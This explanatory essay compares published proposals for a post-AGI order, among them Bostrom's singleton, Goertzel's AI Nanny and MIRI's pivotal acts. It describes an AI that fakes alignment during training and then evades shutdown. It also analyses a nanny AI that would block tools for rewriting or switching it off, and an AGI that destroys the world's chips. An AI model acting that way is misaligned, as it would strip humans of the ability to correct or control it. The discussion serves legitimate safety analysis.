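# What a stabilizing order after AGI must prevent: the published proposals compared

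## What a stabilizing order is and how the proposals are compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human mental work at least as well as humans do. A stabilizing order is any lasting arrangement meant to keep a world with AGI from catastrophe. It might be a single authority above all states (a "singleton", in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term), a treaty, a balance of threats, or a set of incentives that makes cooperation the better choice. Philosophers, computer scientists and policy researchers have proposed orders of all these kinds, and they disagree about what such an order has to stop. Some want to ban only rival AI projects, while others list ten or more dangers, from engineered plagues to the mistreatment of software that can feel.

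An AGI could do the desk work of an accountant, a patent lawyer and a research chemist as well as the people who hold those jobs now. Researchers have not agreed on where the threshold for AGI lies. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), set it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that standard, arguing that human thinking is not itself general. The disagreement matters in practice because a rule that takes effect "once AGI exists" can't be applied without a test for whether it does. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. One such system might design better vaccines than the leading immunologists and also plan better military campaigns than the leading generals.

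### Why AGI might call for a new order

The argument starts from how much AI could speed up research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the mental labor that AI systems can supply grows more than 500 times faster than the human supply. This difference has little effect while AI does only a small share of the world's research. Once AI's share rivals the human one, total research effort starts to grow at something like AI's pace, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century's worth of technological progress would then probably happen in less than ten years.

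To show what that would be like, they replay the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Speeding up laboratories tenfold would not make people think, argue or pass laws ten times faster, so a fairer picture than a uniformly faster history is a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for an hour and forty minutes a day.

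How much of this comes true depends on the field. Mathematics and computer science can move quickly on reasoning alone, while drug development and particle physics have to wait for slow or expensive experiments. Some people who expect AGI soon don't seem to expect an upheaval on this scale. If they are right, the case for a special order is much weaker, because existing institutions would have time to learn from their mistakes.

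Rapid progress would also put dangerous tools within reach of more people. Cheaper gene synthesis lowers the skill and money a group needs to engineer a pathogen, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a single release could kill most people on Earth without serious preparations. The danger depends partly on the offense-defense balance, or whether a given technology makes it cheaper to attack or to protect. Swarms of small drones currently favor the attacker because they cost much less to build and fly than to stop. Germ-killing ultraviolet lamps in public buildings would shift the balance for pathogens toward the defender. If attacks remain cheap enough for thousands of groups to afford, deterring nearly all of those groups is not enough.

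Some advantages might also become permanent through lock-in, which is when a choice or arrangement becomes practically impossible to reverse. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who can desert. A dictator with an army of obedient robots would not depend on them, and could store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and use it to replace the whole workforce whenever loyalty seemed to slip.

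Economic leads could become entrenched in a similar way, as MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate with a toy calculation. Suppose growth keeps accelerating, so that an economy's size at time *t* is e^(t²), and country A is one unit of time ahead of country B on the same curve. A's economy is then e^((t+1)²) ÷ e^(t²) = e^(2t+1) times the size of B's, or about 20 times at *t* = 1 and about 150 times at *t* = 2. With ordinary exponential growth, where size is e^t, the same head start leaves A permanently about 2.7 times as large as B. The risk that a small lead becomes dominance therefore depends on AI making growth accelerate, and on B not copying A's methods or interfering along the way.

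The risk of the gravest outcomes is called existential risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would destroy that potential, as would a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Lock-in overlaps with existential risk but is not the same thing. For example, a regime that permanently grabbed 1 percent of all resources would have locked something in, but most of humanity's future would still be open.

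A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and may be able to feel or have interests. A faithful software copy of someone's brain might be one. Nobody knows what it takes for a machine to be conscious, and companies have commercial reasons to distort the evidence in either direction. An AI companion sells better if it appears to have feelings, while the owner of an AI workforce would rather it denied having any. If digital minds can suffer, anyone with enough computers could make billions of them suffer. That would create an s-risk, a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a small-scale version, in which an extortionist creates digital beings and threatens to torment them to pressure someone who cares. The same threat from a power that ran the computers of many star systems would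 be an s-risk.

None of this settles whether the world needs an order designed in advance. Karl Popper favored what he called piecemeal engineering: find the most urgent problem, fix it, go on to the next, and distrust grand designs. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, an essay for the research group Forethought, MacAskill sees a lot in favor of that approach. But he thinks it fails when many huge problems arrive together, because it gives no way to choose between, say, speeding AI up to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security. This reply is fair, but it shows only that people need priorities, not that they need a prohibition list (the outcomes or actions an order must prevent) or a strong enforcer (whoever or whatever makes the prohibitions hold). Several of the proposals include little of either.

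### Four questions, tried on the nuclear test ban

A world government and a program of better vaccines are hard to compare directly. It is easier to compare what each proposal forbids, whom it restricts, who enforces it, and for how long.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is a good trial case, and its articles contain an answer to each question. They are reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). The treaty forbids every nuclear explosion, military or peaceful, but not owning nuclear weapons or building more of them. The ban binds the states that join, and each must apply it to all people and companies on its territory and to its own citizens anywhere in the world.

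A worldwide network of monitoring stations, backed by on-site inspections, checks whether members comply with the treaty. If a member breaks the rule, the conference of members can suspend its rights under the treaty, recommend collective measures that international law allows, and take the matter to the United Nations, but the conference commands no force of its own. The treaty has unlimited duration, though any member may leave on six months' notice if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

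In practice, the treaty is not yet in force. All 44 listed states must ratify it first, and nine ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. James Lindsay, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, counts 179 ratifications as of September 2026 and describes the treaty as in a sort of limbo. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, report that the more than 300 monitoring stations work even so and detected all six North Korean tests. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

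The network detected six explosions and prevented none, though North Korea never signed the treaty and so did not violate it. Yet no other country has exploded a nuclear device this century. The expectation that one test would lead to others probably restrains other countries more than the treaty's formal mechanisms do. In August 2026, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, similarly warned that a resumption of testing would "risk triggering reciprocal tests and an arms race" (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty at divisive time*, Associated Press).

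The third question therefore needs care, because a proposal can be strong on detection and weak on prevention. Whether that is good enough depends on its threat model, its account of who or what causes the catastrophe and by which steps. The world survived six nuclear tests by a state outside the test ban. An author who believes that one uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy humanity would expect a similar order for AI to fail the first time anyone defied it. The fourth question matters for a similar reason. Six months' notice of withdrawal is tolerable for a ban on explosions, but a state that could leave an AI treaty on those terms might build something irreversible soon after the notice ran out.

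### The ten dangers

The comparison has a row for each of ten dangers. Most of the examples here come from MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose list of dangers is among the longest.

1. Superintelligence that no one controls. An AI fakes good behavior during training, then copies itself and compromises the systems meant to shut it down.
2. Any rival project to build superintelligence. On this view a second project is a danger in itself, however careful its engineers are.
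3. Mass-destruction weapons in many hands. These include engineered pathogens, drone swarms and whatever else becomes cheap enough for a small group.
4. Arms races and war between major powers. A state with a truly effective missile defense could launch a nuclear first strike without fearing the reply. A leading power that saw a rival about to acquire one might attack while it still could.
5. Seizure of power by a small group. The people who build an automated army might leave themselves a hidden way to command it.
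6. Early choices that cannot be undone. Two governments might hand a treaty to AI enforcers that go on applying it after both governments have come to regret it.
7. Races to claim space. Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so whoever first builds industry beyond it could outgrow everyone else without firing a shot.
8. Competition that selects against what people value. Countries that cut corners on safety or ethics grow faster, and the careful ones lower their standards to keep up. Or people hand one job after another to more competent AI until they have little say left in how society runs.
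9. Extreme suffering, including that of digital minds.
10. Abuse by the enforcer itself. Surveillance good enough to find a bioterrorist is good enough to find a dissident.

The rows overlap, and some of the boundaries are a matter of judgment. A rival project may or may not lead to an uncontrolled superintelligence, so an author can fear that outcome and still tolerate several projects. A coup and a lock-in often come together, but a coup can happen without a lock-in if the junta falls within a year, and a lock-in can happen without a coup if a population freely votes for something it can never take back. Preventing the harm in the last row can also conflict with preventing the others, because an enforcer that can see and do more is better able to stop a plague or a war but can also do more harm if it turns on the people it is supposed to protect.

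### The four codes

Each proposal gets one of four codes for each danger. "Named" means the text presents the danger as something the order must prevent. The test ban would get this code for abuse by the enforcer, because its members must refrain from abusing the right of verification and its inspectors may not take instructions from any government. "Implied" means the order would have to prevent the danger to work as described, though the author does not list it. For example, a worldwide ban on every rival AI project would end the race between those projects, even if its author never mentions arms races.

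"Met by means other than prohibition" covers authors who take a danger seriously and answer it with defenses, incentives or better institutions. An author who would stockpile protective suits and track new pathogens but leave pathogen research legal belongs here. "Absent" means the text contains no answer to the danger. The test ban, for example, is marked "absent" on digital minds.

The coding is this reference's own reading, and some authors would surely dispute an entry, most likely where the choice was between "implied" and "absent". A danger may be absent because the author thinks it is small, expects a later and wiser society to deal with it, or was writing about something else. Some of the texts predate modern AI by a decade or more, so if they don't mention the welfare of AI systems, for example, we can infer little about what their authors would want now. Others describe how to reach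 AGI safely more than how to live with it afterwards, so a proposal for a ban that lasts until researchers solve a technical problem may not address who should own the asteroids.

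## A single world authority with few duties: Bostrom and Goertzel

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, whether from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and who gets which territory.

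A democratic world republic would fit this definition, and so would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Even a moral code could become a singleton if its followers favored one another over outsiders, since outsiders would then have a selfish reason to join. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

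Bostrom thinks a superintelligent singleton could be a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions, such as peace, and otherwise remain almost undetectable in daily life. It would not have to be the huge, slow and meddlesome bureaucracy that people tend to imagine, always looking for more to run. People could hold elections, quarrel and compete much as the citizens of a liberal democracy do now. Presumably they would notice the enforcer only if they tried something like building a doomsday weapon.

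### Four problems for a singleton to solve

All singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what suits it best and everyone ends up worse off. Bostrom names four such problems that he thinks may be unsolvable while the world has many independent powers.

The first is arms races, including races for future weapons based on nanotechnology. Two states can both prefer disarmament and still keep arming, because neither can be sure the other has stopped. The race is costly even if it never leads to war.

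The second is a race to colonize space that uses up resources everyone could have shared. He relies on a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which the colonists who put the most into spreading quickly reach new territory first. After a long race, the frontier therefore belongs to colonists who use up whatever they find.

The third is extreme inequality. A state, an elite or one person might gain a decisive technological lead, for example by building superintelligence, and use it to harm everyone else or take an enormous share of the world's resources. Bostrom admits that the winner might well become a singleton too, but he argues that an authority that existed before anyone had the lead could have divided the gains more fairly.

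The last danger is evolution toward a dystopia. The traits that help people or machines multiply may not be worth having. Suppose software minds could copy themselves, and the ones that never played or made friends got more work done and could afford more copies. After enough generations, hardly anyone would play or have friends. A singleton could change which traits help minds multiply, perhaps by taxing the copies.

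This list omits superintelligence that no one controls. The essay discusses AI mainly as a way for somebody to get a decisive lead or for a singleton to form.

The singleton's power to stop threats to its own supremacy fills part of the gap. A runaway superintelligence would threaten almost any authority, so a singleton that can prevent all such threats must be able to prevent that one. Bostrom also expects that an agency with a decisive lead could keep others from catching up, especially in technologies that matter for its security. But the people under the authority may need protection from dangers that don't threaten its supremacy. If a machine ran the world, for example, it could survive a plague that killed every human being. The power is also no help before the singleton exists, and if the singleton is itself the uncontrolled superintelligence, the power makes the disaster permanent.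 This report therefore codes the 2005 essay as "implied" for uncontrolled AI, except where that AI is the singleton.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom approaches the problem through technology, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray balls are technologies that do both good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which he attributes to luck.

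As an example of a dangerous technology, Bostrom imagines a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. No government could confiscate all the world's glass and metal, or keep the method secret for long, because other physicists would rediscover it. Among billions of people, some would blow up a city out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what happened.

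The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is the condition of the world today, and it has three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that are illegal and that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
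2. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Such a death toll would now be more than 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, it is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. The threshold is still well below extinction because Bostrom wants to know when the danger would justify drastic measures, and people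 who hate surveillance might accept a lot of it to prevent the loss of whole regions.

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls into four types. In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes too easy. For example, five semi-skilled people might be able to make a germ in a year that could kill billions from a single release. If they could make only one crude nuclear bomb in that time, the world might not count as vulnerable, because most cities would survive.

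In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have a strong incentive to do something devastating. For example, if missile submarines became easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever of two nuclear rivals struck first would escape retaliation, and each would know that the other knew this.

In Type-2b, a great many weak actors each do a little damage. Bostrom's example is a planet that would warm by 15 or 20°C from the same emissions that might warm ours by 3°C.

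The remaining type, Type-0, is a matter of bad luck. Even perfectly coordinated actors would go ahead with the technology, because they had misjudged its risk. For example, a physics experiment might set off a reaction that turned the planet into "strange matter". Analysis suggests that the chance is negligible, but the analysis could have hidden flaws. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would contribute nothing.

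The 2019 paper mentions superintelligence in an endnote, as a possible Type-2a case. The leading developer in a race might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and giving up the lead to someone more reckless. The 2005 essay did not name this race as a danger.

### Why policing and world governance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world stable: restrict technology, change people's motives, police individuals far better, or govern states far better. He thinks that halting all invention is unrealistic and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favors slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but if the protection is much harder to invent than the weapon, this only delays the danger.

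Changing people's motives does little to reduce Type-1 dangers. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who would destroy a city might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether it would take one such person or thousands to devastate civilization. If the number needed could lie anywhere across three orders of magnitude, with each order equally likely, halving the number of willing people covers only log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3 of one order, or about 10 percent of the range. Across six orders, it covers about 5 percent.

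A similar calculation applies to Type-2b. Suppose an action saves each person a fraction X of their yearly income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. Bostrom thinks an X below 1 percent might be enough to tempt half the world. If people became so much more altruistic that it took 2 percent to tempt them instead of 1, this would avert disaster only if X was between the two.

The remaining options are policing and governance. Policing stops the lone bomber but cannot stop two governments from attacking each other. Governance could do that, for instance by ordering them to dismantle their nuclear weapons and sending inspectors. A dangerous enough germ would require both, since one state that refused to watch its citizens would put everybody else at risk.

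Bostrom illustrates extreme policing with a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send a constant feed to AI systems, which pass anything suspicious to human officers. The officers can call the wearer or send police or a drone. Tagging everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world GDP. Building the system would take years, but a catastrophe might come with only days or even hours of warning, so a government that wanted this protection would have to build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off.

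The authority has to suppress acts that nearly everybody abhors and settle disputes that could end in devastation, but it need not make states cooperate on anything else. Bostrom also does not require it to be legitimate. His argument would allow a single superpower that could impose its will in an emergency.

Bostrom also does not recommend any of this. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes that it gives one reason for stronger policing and governance, which people still have to weigh against the opposing reasons, and he says almost nothing about those.

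### Replies to the hypothesis

Hanson, whose model of the space race Bostrom had used in 2005, answered a draft of the paper in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He wrote that he had never seen a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers, though many people in technology had been saying so. He added a remark by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for such a trend and found no strong one. The AK-47 rifle and the nuclear bomb are about equal in lethality per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

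This is a good answer to the claim that the danger is already rising, but a weaker one to the hypothesis itself, which needs only one exceptional invention in the future. For example, no one could have predicted the power of the Hiroshima bomb from a 1938 chart of the power of explosives.

Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". Extreme scenarios can favor less government as well as more, and nobody has a good way to weigh the two kinds against each other. Bostrom passed over the drawbacks of strong governance because they were well known, but Hanson replies that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits should also look for unfamiliar drawbacks. That seems right, and it limits what the 2019 argument can establish on its own.

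In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen calls the opposite view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are. Nielsen believed something like this for most of his life but has come to doubt it. He thinks most people who work on advanced technology have never seriously grappled with the question.

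Nielsen also points out that whether a discovery is dangerous doesn't depend on physics alone. Whether a new virus can cause a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems it meets, and a fire does less harm in a city with fire engines. It might therefore be possible to protect people without watching everyone. Nielsen suspects that such protections exist, though he does not say which he prefers.

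Instead, Nielsen asks whether surveillance itself could be improved. He wants "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic plots while guaranteeing people at least as much liberty as they have now. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about a typical citizen, yet serious abuses seem to be rare. Most surveillance agencies have little outside oversight and seldom share the work with bodies that have different motives, so there should be easy improvements to make. Nielsen has no design yet, and the comparison with Apple is limited because, as he says himself, Apple does not have the power of life and death over him, whereas Bostrom's freedom officers could have people arrested.

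### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had already proposed a machine for much the same job in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He wanted to delay what he and others call the Singularity, the point at which self-improving AI changes the world faster than humans can follow. He argued that nobody can halt technology, that it lets people do more damage with less money and skill, and that humans are getting worse at monitoring it. He also considered a permanent ban on new technology undesirable. He therefore suggested that humanity might build a limited AI to keep order while people work out what kind of Singularity they want.

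The nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its preprogrammed goals would include the following:

1. A strong inhibition against changing those goals.
2. A strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own general intelligence.
3. A duty to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
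4. A duty to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of common goods such as food, housing and computers.
5. A duty to stop people from developing any technology that would threaten its work on the other goals.
6. A strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew in advance.
7. A duty to keep an open mind when intelligent, thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals.

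Abolishing disease and scarcity goes well beyond the role of a subtle enforcer and would amount to running a welfare state on a scale no government has tried. Goertzel, who says he hates bosses and bureaucracies, calls the whole idea odious and compares it to government, which he also considers odious but necessary.

Either one party would have to install the nanny without asking anyone else, a pivotal act in the next section's terms, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely than they did in 2011. The nanny's builders might add a secret override that made it obey only them. Goertzel answers that people who suspected this would probably capture the builders and torture them for the password, which would give the builders a reason not to add the override. He adds that an open and democratic international project would make such an override less likely.

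### How much the nanny could forbid

Goal 5 is the nanny's main prohibition, though Goertzel does not list the technologies he has in mind. It is broader than it first appears, but its reach is clear only when it is read together with the nanny's other goals and the tools the nanny needs to pursue them.

Any AI as capable as the nanny could defeat it, so the nanny would have to stop every project to build one. Goertzel accepts this and compares the nanny to an intelligent person who supervises the projects of a room full of chimps. He also relies on the nanny's lack of rivals to answer the researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that AI systems of almost any kind will tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel replies that this applies to an AI that competes with rough equals, and the nanny would have none. Its good behavior would then partly depend on its keeping a monopoly for the full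 200 years.

The nanny also can't stop activity it can't observe, so strong encryption, rooms shielded from its sensors, and space colonies too distant to inspect would all be threats. A laboratory that makes vaccines can often make pathogens too, so gene synthesis would be forbidden even though the duty to end disease calls for more of it. The nanny could resolve this conflict by doing the research itself and closing the human laboratories.

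More worryingly, goal 1 requires the nanny to keep its goals, so any tool that lets people rewrite them or switch it off is a threat, and under goal 5 the nanny would have to prevent people from developing such tools. Goertzel answers only "Oops" when an imagined critic asks what happens if somebody spots a fatal flaw just after the launch.

Goal 3 comes close to contradicting goal 5. The nanny has to hand over to a more intelligent AI, but nothing could threaten the nanny more before the handover. If it stopped all work on such an AI, it would have no successor. It would have to allow some of the research and decide how much was safe, so the people who were supposed to be working out a better future would have only the tools that the nanny let them use.

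How much the nanny would block also depends on how large a risk counts as a threat. Suppose people would otherwise invent 10,000 things in 200 years, and each had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of disabling the nanny. The chance that at least one did would be 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63 percent. To keep the total risk near 1 percent, the nanny would have to block everything with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of disabling it, and very few general-purpose technologies would clearly fall below that threshold.

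Goal 6 sets some limit on what the nanny could ban. A strong majority would presumably be outraged by a ban on all computers, so the nanny would be reluctant to impose one. But it might allow a ban that 40 percent of people hated, and the nanny itself would predict what people would think. Goertzel does not rank the goals, so it is unclear which would take priority in a conflict. He calls the list highly simplified, and a finished design might settle some of this. Even on a narrow reading of the goals, though, the nanny would have to ban rival AI and the most effective means of hiding it.

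Goertzel's 200-year time limit is flexible. He chose the number more or less arbitrarily, and he mentions the option of restarting the nanny for another couple of hundred years if people still don't know how to proceed when the time runs out. In his 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considers a nanny designed to prevent the Singularity forever.

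### Whether a nanny is easier to build

The proposal makes sense only if people can build a safe nanny sooner than a Friendly AI, a superintelligence whose goals stay good for humans even as it rewrites itself. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked on AI risk, doubted that people could. According to the wiki of LessWrong, a forum on AI and rationality, they argued in a book chapter that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI.

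Goertzel had answered a stronger version of the objection before their chapter came out, from someone who told him that a nanny would be even harder to build than a Friendly AI. He found this wholly implausible. Keeping goals stable through radical self-improvement raises deep philosophical and technical problems, and nobody can be sure what a mind far beyond their own will do. He argued that the nanny avoids both difficulties because it stays only somewhat smarter than people and changes slowly, so building it is "merely" a very difficult engineering project.

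This reply covers only some of the problems, because the nanny's builders would still have to make a machine understand "involuntary death", or "what a strong majority would oppose", well enough to be trusted with the planet. Goertzel concedes that nobody could specify the goals precisely, and that the nanny might misinterpret even an instruction to consider whether it had misinterpreted its goals. He calls this a tough problem without a perfect solution and says the proposal should be judged against the alternatives.

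He also assumed that programmers would write the AI's goals down explicitly. If the first AGI were something like a copy of the brain, which its designers only weakly understood, he granted that turning it into a nanny might be harder. Today's leading systems are not copies of brains, but they learn from data and their developers understand their inner workings only in part. They are therefore closer to the case he thought might be harder, and Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection is stronger now than when they made it.

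### If the one authority goes bad

Bostrom himself raised a more basic objection in 2005, which applies even if the engineers succeed. An ordinary state can go bad too, but other countries limit the damage, and a singleton would have no other countries around it. Rivals overtake a state with a ruinous economy, or they intervene, and some of its people leave. Foreign inventions reach it, and the example of more successful societies encourages its reformers. Millions of East Germans moved to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and many of those who stayed could watch West German television.

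Better surveillance and mind control might also make a singleton stable forever. In 2019 Bostrom described a world government as a possible single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured it, the regime might never permit the experiments that could show people a better way to live. That would end what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls competition between values.

A world government could cause the kind of devastation it is meant to prevent. In an endnote to the 2019 paper, Bostrom considers rulers who would kill much of their own population to stay in power. Today they would face revolts and a ruined economy. AI police could put down the revolts and robots could replace the workers, although he thinks that in many cases the same machines would give the rulers less to gain from killing.

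Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep many different societies going inside its borders, and that a surveillance system could require several independent parties to agree before anyone saw the data. These safeguards would help against careless officials and small conspiracies. They are much weaker against the authority itself, which by definition can prevent any internal threat to its supremacy and might come to see an independent party with a veto as such a threat.

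Giving the authority few duties doesn't solve the problem either, because even a subtle enforcer needs enough surveillance and force to stop every secret bioweapon. It could use the same surveillance and force to enforce a religion instead.

Bostrom's best reply is that the world may get a singleton anyway. In 2005 he thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form one. In 2019 he argued that a well-meant surveillance project, begun in calm times, might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. These are reasons to care about who builds the first such system and how, but Bostrom's reply doesn't include a way to correct the result.

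## One decisive act to stop rival AI projects: Yudkowsky and MIRI

Goertzel's nanny would police the world for up to 200 years and help abolish disease. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has argued for giving the first powerful AI a much smaller job. It would carry out what he calls a pivotal act, a single action that keeps everyone else from building an AI that destroys humanity, and people would work out the rest afterwards.

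The *Pivotal act* entry on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained ideas about AI, defines the term as an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The entry dates from 2015, when "pivotal" also covered disasters such as an AI wiping out humanity. In November 2021, with Yudkowsky's agreement, Rob Bensinger of MIRI limited the definition to beneficial acts. Most people already used the word that way, and the old sense made it hard to discuss how difficult a pivotal act would be, because destroying the world looks much easier than saving it.

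Yudkowsky made the standard strict to stop researchers from calling their work pivotal just because it might help indirectly. He compares AI research to dealing cards from a deck with a few aces until one comes up. A red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, and a black ace is one that ends in catastrophe. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 percent to 90 percent would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be very welcome but would not count, and neither would a cure for cancer, which leaves the deck unchanged.

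A pivotal act can be peaceful. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a limited AI makes software copies of fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, so each can do a year's work on AI safety in under an hour. But the debate is about acts that shut down other AI projects.

### From a hard problem to a single task

Yudkowsky discussed the reasoning online in September 2021 with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful than he was. Yudkowsky started from the claim that alignment, getting an AI to act as its makers intend, is extremely difficult. In "AGI Ruin", his 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he wrote that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

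He also expected AGI to spread quickly. At best, he told Ngo, there would be a period of three months to two years in which only a few groups had it. Those few could agree not to make their systems dangerously powerful. Once many groups had the code, some would make their systems dangerously powerful anyway.

On this view, a single failure would kill everyone, so every project has to succeed. If ten projects each had an independent 90 percent chance of building a safe system, the chance that all ten would succeed would be 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. With thirty projects, it would be about 4 percent. The calculation assumes that safe AI systems give no protection against an unsafe one, which some of Yudkowsky's critics deny.

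The first careful project therefore has to use its AGI to stop the others before the period runs out. Yudkowsky knew of no way to do this without AGI, and if there were one, people could use it now. More capable systems are harder to align, so the project should look for the least dangerous system that can still stop the others. Ngo suggested having the AI work on alignment faster than humans could. Yudkowsky answered that such an AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, which he considered more dangerous than a feat of engineering.

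### Why the list has one item

MIRI (2017) reached the same conclusion by working backward from a good long-run future. Nobody can yet say with confidence what such a future looks like, so humanity first needs a stable period in which to find out. That requires ending what MIRI calls the acute risk period, the years in which AGI might cause an existential catastrophe at any time. MIRI thought the most likely way to end it was a technology developed with the help of a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with only the abilities this job requires.

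The project that built it would need trustworthy leaders, tight secrecy, a good understanding of how its system solved problems, and a long enough lead to spend time on safety. MIRI knew of no project that met all these conditions. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* says that the list described how a good outcome was most likely to come about, whoever built the system, though some readers had taken it for MIRI's own plan to build AGI.

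MIRI would leave all other problems, such as who owns space and how to treat digital minds, for the stable period, for two reasons. First, each additional task would require the AI to have more abilities, which MIRI expected to make alignment much harder. An AI that only has to stop other projects doesn't need a theory of fair shares or of which machines can feel. Second, MIRI expected that people who made permanent decisions about the long-term future in a hurry would get them catastrophically wrong.

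Stopping rival projects is thus the only prohibition, and its purpose is to prevent uncontrolled superintelligence. MIRI took the danger of irreversible early choices just as seriously, but its answer was to buy time for reflection. Bensinger once described the end of the acute risk period a little more broadly, as the point when random people can no longer suddenly kill everyone with AGI or bioweapons. That would add weapons of mass destruction to what the order must prevent.

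Leaving a danger for later makes sense only if it can wait. The treatment of digital minds might be able to wait if few of them exist yet, but the risk of war between major powers cannot, because a project that disabled its rivals' computers could start such a war the same day.

### How one act becomes permanent enforcement

Yudkowsky usually illustrates a pivotal act with an AGI that destroys all the world's AI chips. He uses the example to convey how much power such an act would take and how far outside acceptable politics it would be, not as a proposal. He told Ngo that he had a different act in mind, which he did not describe. He said it would be easier to align an AGI to carry out that act, but that the act would be just as unacceptable.

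Even as an illustration, destroying AI chips has an obvious problem because manufacturers would make more. They might rebuild the whole industry within a generation. In the meantime, better algorithms might let older hardware run AGI, and designers could disguise new AI chips as ordinary processors. The world would then face the same danger again, and governments would probably be angrier.

Yudkowsky accepts that destroying the chips would not be enough. In his view, the act is pivotal only if it also prevents people from building new AI systems, so that AGI development stays suspended until someone lifts the suspension. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a 2022 LessWrong post, criticizes stretching the term to cover anything that delays AGI for a few years or decades. A commenter there makes an exception for a delay that comes with a plan for using the time. For example, a six-year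 delay would count if humanity had a plan that was sure to work within six years.

Without such a plan, the single act becomes a permanent job. Someone has to keep recognizing AI chips as the designs change, search for hidden factories, and hold off every government whose property the AGI destroyed. The work also has to be almost perfect. If the chance of a rival project slipping through were 1 percent each year, the chance of at least one doing so in fifty years would be about 39 percent (1 − 0.99^50).

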